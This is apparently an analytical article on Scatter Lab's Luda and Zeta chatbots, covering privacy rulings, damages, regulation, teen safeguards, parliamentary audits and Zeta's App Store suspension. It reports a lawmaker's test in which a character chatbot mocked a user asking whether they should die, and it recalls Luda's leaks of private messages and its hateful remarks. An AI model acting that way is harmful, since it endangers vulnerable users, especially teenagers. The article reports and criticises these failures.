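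Scatter Lab could destroy everything it had derived from the original chats and still hold the chats themselves because, as Koo reports, it would delete them only on request. This again favoured the person who had uploaded the chat, since the other person often didn't know it had been uploaded. Scatter Lab also couldn't recall the sentences on GitHub from anyone who had downloaded them during those 15 months.

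### The users' lawsuit

The users who had begun organising a lawsuit in January 2021 recruited plaintiffs through a website for joint lawsuits. Kang reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 people had applied there by the evening of 21 January. About 300 were to take part at first, or one in every 2,000 affected users.

On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to compensate the plaintiffs, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts the award at up to 400,000 won per person. The court found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently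 and that it needed no consent because the training was scientific research.

In court, Scatter Lab argued that it had been allowed to use the messages without consent. That argument fits poorly with its April 2021 statement, in which it took responsibility for the violation. Disputing only how much it owed would have been consistent with that statement.

The ruling on research is the most important part for other developers, and possibly the least secure. The PIPC holds that training an AI model can be research. The court may have thought only that Scatter Lab's training wasn't research, because the company was preparing a commercial chatbot with data it hadn't disguised properly. If the court meant that training for a commercial product is never research, it disagreed with the regulator, and many companies would have to rethink how they use old customer data.

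Although the damages are small for the company, they are large compared with the fine. If all of the roughly 300 original applicants had stayed in the case and each received the maximum, the total would have been 120 million won, slightly more than the PIPC's fine, which covered all users. If all 600,000 users had sued and won the same amount each, the total would have been 240 billion won. The deterrent effect of such a lawsuit therefore depends almost entirely on how many people join, and very few did.

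MLex's *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* reports that Scatter Lab appealed the judgment. Hogan Lovells still listed the case as under appeal in April 2026. Until a higher court rules, the judgment shows how one court saw the case and is weaker evidence of what Korean law requires.

### Influence on policy

The clearest effect on policy is the PIPC's checklist. Jo reports that the regulator announced the checklist, meant to help AI companies handle personal information, together with the decision. The checklist, published on 31 May 2021, doesn't name Scatter Lab, but the PIPC very likely had Luda in mind when it chose the examples. It warned developers about the phrase "new service", drafted a consent form for training a chatbot on private chats, and explained why running a service isn't research.

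The checklist's effect is less clear. On 13 January 2021, civic groups had demanded "realistic and clear legal norms" for AI instead of reliance on companies' goodwill, Asia Economy reported. Some of the checklist's 16 items explain duties that PIPA already imposed, and the others are recommendations. The checklist made the law easier to follow, particularly for small companies without lawyers, but added no new legal duties.

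The decision itself was probably the more important precedent. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe the affair as the first in South Korea to raise the question of whether using personal information to train AI falls outside the purpose for which a company collected it. After April 2021, developers at least knew that the regulator was prepared to rule that it does.

Some developments connected with the Luda affair clearly had other origins. The Ministry of Science and ICT published its AI ethics standards in December 2020, before the scandal broke, and the PIPC drew on them for the checklist. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) overturned a judgment in favour of customers who had asked their mobile phone company not to pseudonymise their data, in a dispute that began in October 2020, two months before Luda's launch. The PIPC had told developers in 2021 that people could make this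 demand before pseudonymisation took place, so the ruling may have weakened a right that mattered to people in the position of Scatter Lab's users.

The basic question remained open after the PIPC's decision. Nearly five years later, *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by the state-run Korea Legislation Research Institute, still described an urgent need for rules that protect personal data without hindering AI.

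PIPA's penalties became heavier on 11 September 2026, another change with no documented link to Luda. *금융회사 정보보호·개인정보 규제 변화*, a briefing for financial companies by the law firm Hwawoo, explains that the maximum surcharge rises from 3 to 10 per cent of total turnover in the most serious cases, such as repeated intentional violations or harm to ten million people. Scatter Lab's 600,000 users would have been far too few to meet the second condition. The same amendment also makes a company's chief executive ultimately responsible for its handling of personal information, which would have applied more directly to Kim Jong-yoon.

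## Safety promises in Lee Luda 2.0 and Zeta

The rulings on Luda's data left Scatter Lab to decide what a safe companion would be, and its definition has since broadened. For Lee Luda 2.0, safety mostly meant keeping the chatbot from repeating private messages or making hateful remarks. For Zeta, which has a large teenage audience, it has come to include limits on which stories users may see, how long they may play and how much they may spend.

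### Rebuilding Luda

In *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025), Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, says the company "could not afford another mistake". She says it built new anonymisation processes, brought in outside experts and "redefined the product".

Anonymisation is a bigger promise than the pseudonymisation Scatter Lab had relied on before, because PIPA doesn't apply to truly anonymous data. It is also very hard to achieve with private chats, because people can be recognised by those who know them even when names are removed. Ha was speaking for the company a few months after it lost the users' lawsuit, so her description is better evidence of what the company tried to do than of how well it succeeded.

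The main technical change was the move from choosing stored sentences to generating new ones. At every step, a generative model takes the conversation *c* and what it has written so far, gives each possible next word or part of a word a probability, and picks one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

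In the earlier example, the first Luda could reveal a woman's address at Haneul Villa because her whole sentence was in the response database. Luda 2.0 would have to put the address together piece by piece, and would probably produce a different building. But language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially repeated ones, and couples may text each other the same address many times. Generating replies makes such a leak much less likely, but the company still has to clean the training data.

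The effect on hate speech is more mixed. A generative model has no stored replies for a developer to delete, and it can write new hateful sentences. But it can also give a tactful answer about immigrants even if no woman in the old database ever gave one.

Scatter Lab therefore had to check conversations as they happened. It began detecting harmful exchanges and penalizing users who abused Luda. Looking at the whole exchange is the right response to Kim's point from 2021 that a sentence that is harmless in one conversation can be discriminatory in another. The penalties are also fair to users who work hard to get around the safeguards. The danger is that the system could mistakenly warn a user who describes being assaulted, since they may use many of the same words as someone threatening Luda. Such a warning would be cruel coming from a supposed friend.

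The company also released Luda 2.0 more slowly than the first Luda, which had gone from a small pilot to a mass audience within weeks. It held a closed test and then an open one in 2022 before the official launch that October. The slower release was probably one of the most useful changes, because the company could find faults while fewer people were exposed to them.

In the same year, Scatter Lab published principles for AI ethics and a checklist for chatbots, which it prepared with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state-funded policy institute. The principles are general commitments, such as developing AI for people and protecting privacy. The checklist has very little on sexual abuse of the chatbot, as Oh pointed out, though a checklist can be more useful than general commitments because it gives staff specific questions to answer. The institute gave the company an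 outside view of its standards, which is different from an outside test of whether the finished chatbot met them.

### How Zeta differs

Scatter Lab launched Zeta in April 2024. Users create characters and fictional worlds and play out stories with them or with ones made by other users. By September 2026, according to Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea, the service had more than 13 million sign-ups across South Korea, Japan, the United States and other countries. It averaged 1.29 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, making it the largest service of its kind in South Korea. *'10대 이용자 절반' 제타 국감 증인 출석* (Lee Seok-hoon, 2026) reports that half of its users are teenagers.

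Scatter Lab wrote Luda's one personality and could change it, but Zeta's users can invent as many personalities as they like. Lee Na-yeon (2026) explains in *'19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐* that checking prepared content in advance can't deal with everything on such a service, because the AI produces the conversation in real time.

A user might create a cold older brother who mocks everyone in his family. Nothing in the description is unsuitable for a 15-year-old, and plenty of television dramas have such a character. A girl playing his sister then writes that she wants to die. The reply most faithful to the character is to mock her. She may want that reply if she is writing a sad scene, but it could be dangerous if she means what she wrote, and her message may be the same in both cases.

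Kim also describes Zeta differently from Luda. In 2021 he spoke of making up for an unequal supply of good relationships. Lee Na-yeon reports that in September 2026, when the company added changing pictures, choices and dice rolls to Zeta's stories, Kim called the new mode a turning point towards a more immersive experience. Two weeks later, the company announced limits to stop teenagers from becoming too immersed. These aims are compatible, since a good novel is immersive too, but a company that earns money from users' time and purchases has less reason to find out when immersion becomes harmful.

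### Zeta's existing safeguards

By October 2026, Zeta had four main safeguards, which Lee Na-yeon describes:

- **Safe Mode**, the default, restricts content of the kind that South Korea classes as harmful to young people.
- **Unlimit Mode** allows freer expression, but only to users whose identity check shows that they are adults.
- If Zeta repeatedly detects expressions about suicide or self-harm, it refers the user to a professional counselling service.
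- The play screen always shows that the other party is an AI.

Safe Mode is a good default, because a child who gives a false age at sign-up still has to pass an identity check to leave it. The constant notice that users are talking to an AI probably achieves less. It prevents deception, but people can become attached to something they know is a program, as the users who wrote to Scatter Lab after Luda's suspension seem to have done.

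Safe Mode matters more, and the outside evidence on it is discouraging but incomplete. In 2025, a reporter who tried Zeta for The Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* found a great deal of profanity and provocative situations. Zeta is open to users from the age of 14. Scatter Lab may have improved the filters since the trial.

Kim Sun-min, a lawmaker of the Rebuilding Korea Party, presented a more recent test at the National Assembly audit on 12 October 2026. Her office used an account without adult verification and switched on Safe Mode. According to Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin's *AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'* (2026), when the user asked whether they should die, the AI mocked them for trying "this trick again". Later in the conversation, it produced scenes of death and mourning.

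The lawmaker was criticising Zeta and two other services, Crack and Bias, and the article doesn't identify which one gave this reply. If it was Zeta, the first answer would not necessarily mean the counselling referral had failed, since the company said the referral responds to repeated expressions. But that would be a reason to change the rule. Waiting for a second or third message avoids interrupting people who are writing fiction, but it also allows a mocking answer to somebody who is asking for help, which does far more harm than an unnecessary helpline notice.

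Even good safeguards will sometimes fail on a service this large. In February 2026 people spent 110 million hours on Zeta, more than twice as many as on ChatGPT, according to statistics that Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *제타·SNS 청소년 보호부터 인앱결제까지*, attributes to the Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee. If one serious failure occurred every 10,000 hours, there would have been 11,000 that month. Kim's earlier argument that no filter can catch everything applies to Zeta as much as it did to Luda, but it also makes the choice of audience more important.

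### The audits and the limits for minors

The National Assembly's science and communications committee first summoned Kim over Zeta in 2025, because of concern that teenagers could encounter sexual or violent conversations, but the session broke down before anyone could question him. In 2026 the same committee summoned him for 12 October, and the education committee for 23 October. He missed both hearings, giving overseas travel as the reason for the first. The company told Lee Na-yeon that the second clashed with a trip abroad he had already planned, which the article describes as a visit to a forum in Japan.

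A prior engagement is a less convincing excuse for missing two hearings eleven days apart, on a subject this serious, than it would be for missing one. Scatter Lab's other chief executive, Park Se-woong, could perhaps have gone to Japan in Kim's place. Kim wasn't to blame for the failed session in 2025, but after two years of summonses, lawmakers had still not been able to question him about Zeta.

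On 12 October, the day of the first hearing, Scatter Lab announced that by the end of 2026 it would limit minors on Zeta to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won of spending a month. Zeta will suggest a break as they approach the daily limit and will block further use or payment when they reach either limit. The company said it had studied how other digital services protect young people and had talked with ministries and the industry.

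Kim said in the announcement that it was important for young users to enjoy Zeta safely and healthily, because it was a new form of entertainment that made the user the hero of the story. He also promised to take an active part in government and industry discussions on protecting users, on the same day that he missed a parliamentary hearing on the subject.

Scatter Lab's competitor Wrtn Technologies had announced the same two limits for Crack in September, to apply from early 2027, with an option for guardians to allow more. Scatter Lab therefore probably didn't invent the limits just for the hearing. Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) reported Scatter Lab's plan on 11 October and presented it as a response to criticism of Zeta for generating sexual conversations with underage characters. Pressure from lawmakers and the press may still have affected when the company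 acted.

The three-hour daily limit still allows about as much use as Zeta's average in February. Dividing that month's 110 million hours by the average of 1.29 million monthly users gives about 85 hours per user, or three hours a day. This figure is rough because the two numbers may come from different surveys and include adults. A few very heavy users may also raise the average, in which case the limit could reduce their time considerably. But a teenager who stopped at the limit every day would still spend about 90 hours a month on Zeta.

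A generous time limit has some merit, since a very strict one might send teenagers to foreign services with weaker protections. But a time limit doesn't control what teenagers see before they reach it, and the most serious complaints are about content. Scatter Lab also has to know which users are minors to apply the limit. Unless it treats every unverified user as a minor, a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 could remain in Safe Mode but avoid the limits on time and spending.

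### The critics' case and proposed rules

At the hearing, Lee Ju-hee argued that teenagers spend too long alone with chatbots, in conversations that neither parents nor teachers can supervise. She said that almost nine in ten Zeta users were in their teens or twenties. Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin (2026) report in *이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"* that she also cited a survey by ChildFund Korea, a children's charity, which found that 52 per cent of young people who had asked a chatbot about self-harm, violence or sexual matters had received a specific answer.

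The survey was about AI chatbots in general, and specific answers aren't always harmful. A teenager may need a clear explanation of contraception, for example. Lee Ju-hee's argument about supervision is stronger. When Luda made a hateful remark in 2021, users posted it online, so the problem became known nationwide. A teenager who has come to depend on a character has less reason to publish the conversation, so the company may be the only other party able to notice a problem.

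Lee Ju-hee asked for a law requiring companies to check users' ages, obtain guardians' consent, limit time spent on the service and respond to dangerous conversations. Kim Sun-min wanted operators, including foreign ones, to register with the government, which would inspect their safeguards and penalise failures. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the Korea Media Communications Commission, agreed with Lee Ju-hee in principle. He promised to work with other ministries on changing either the law on information networks or the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI. He also admitted to Kim Sun-min that there had been gaps in child protection.

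Existing oversight was slow. Kim Sun-min said that 76 of 119 complaints about AI character chats were still under review, and that some had been pending for 494 days, or since June 2025.

In October, the Korea Media Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content, met 15 operators and told them that its monitoring had found exposed female characters and descriptions of sex on some services. It asked them to separate adult content from the rest, to verify ages by mobile phone rather than accept whatever age a user typed, and to screen both users' messages and the AI's replies.

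By 17 November it had also notified several operators, including Scatter Lab, that it was considering designating their services as media harmful to young people. It was still collecting their responses and had not decided. Designation would threaten Zeta's business far more than a three-hour limit would, because the Youth Protection Act bars companies from supplying such material to minors.

### The App Store and the new safety team

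On 7 November 2026, Scatter Lab announced that iPhone users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store. People who already had the app could keep using it and paying for it, and new users could use the web version. The company told Lee Na-yeon that it was discussing the matter with Apple. Ten days later it said that Apple had given no specific reason for the suspension, but that it understood the suspension to be related to user-protection standards in overseas markets.

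Apple had been tightening its rules. On 16 October it revised its guidelines to require developers to prevent and remove AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented to them. In November it announced that apps in which a virtual companion exchanges romantic or sexual content with the user must be rated at least 18. Three similar foreign apps, PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai, had reportedly disappeared from the store in October, while Wrtn's three apps remained available.

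The new age rating probably wasn't the direct cause, because Apple introduced it on 16 November, nine days after Scatter Lab's notice. PolyBuzz had reportedly disappeared on 15 October, a day before the revised guidelines. Apple may have acted on older rules or on concerns about particular apps.

Whatever the cause, the rating will be a problem for Zeta because Scatter Lab lets teenagers use a restricted version of the same service. Apple's rule treats romance with a virtual companion as unsuitable for anyone under 18, even if it isn't sexual. Wrtn plans to raise Crack's rating on iPhones from 15 to 18. If Scatter Lab did the same, it would have to turn away many of its current iPhone users or remove romance from the version they see.

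Scatter Lab announced a Trust and Safety team on 17 November, when the app was still missing from the store and the limits for minors were still only planned. Edaily reports that Kim leads the team himself. The company said that half of its main AI developers would work on models for checking content and conversations. These models are to review a story's text and images when it is created, released and shown to users, and to give each story an age rating. A separate model is to prevent inappropriate replies during play, using standards that depend on the user's age. The company also plans to use user complaints and regular sample checks to correct its policies and models.

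This is a much more serious commitment than the keyword list additions Kim described in January 2021. It covers both the stories users write and the replies the AI generates, so it at least fits the way Zeta works. It also suggests that the earlier safeguards had considerable gaps. In October, Scatter Lab had said its referral to counselling was already working, but the November plan listed guidance for users when Zeta detects sensitive content about suicide or self-harm as a future feature. The company may have meant a broader version that responds to the first sign. Repeating Kim Sun-min's test once the new models are running would be better evidence of their quality than the number of developers assigned to them.
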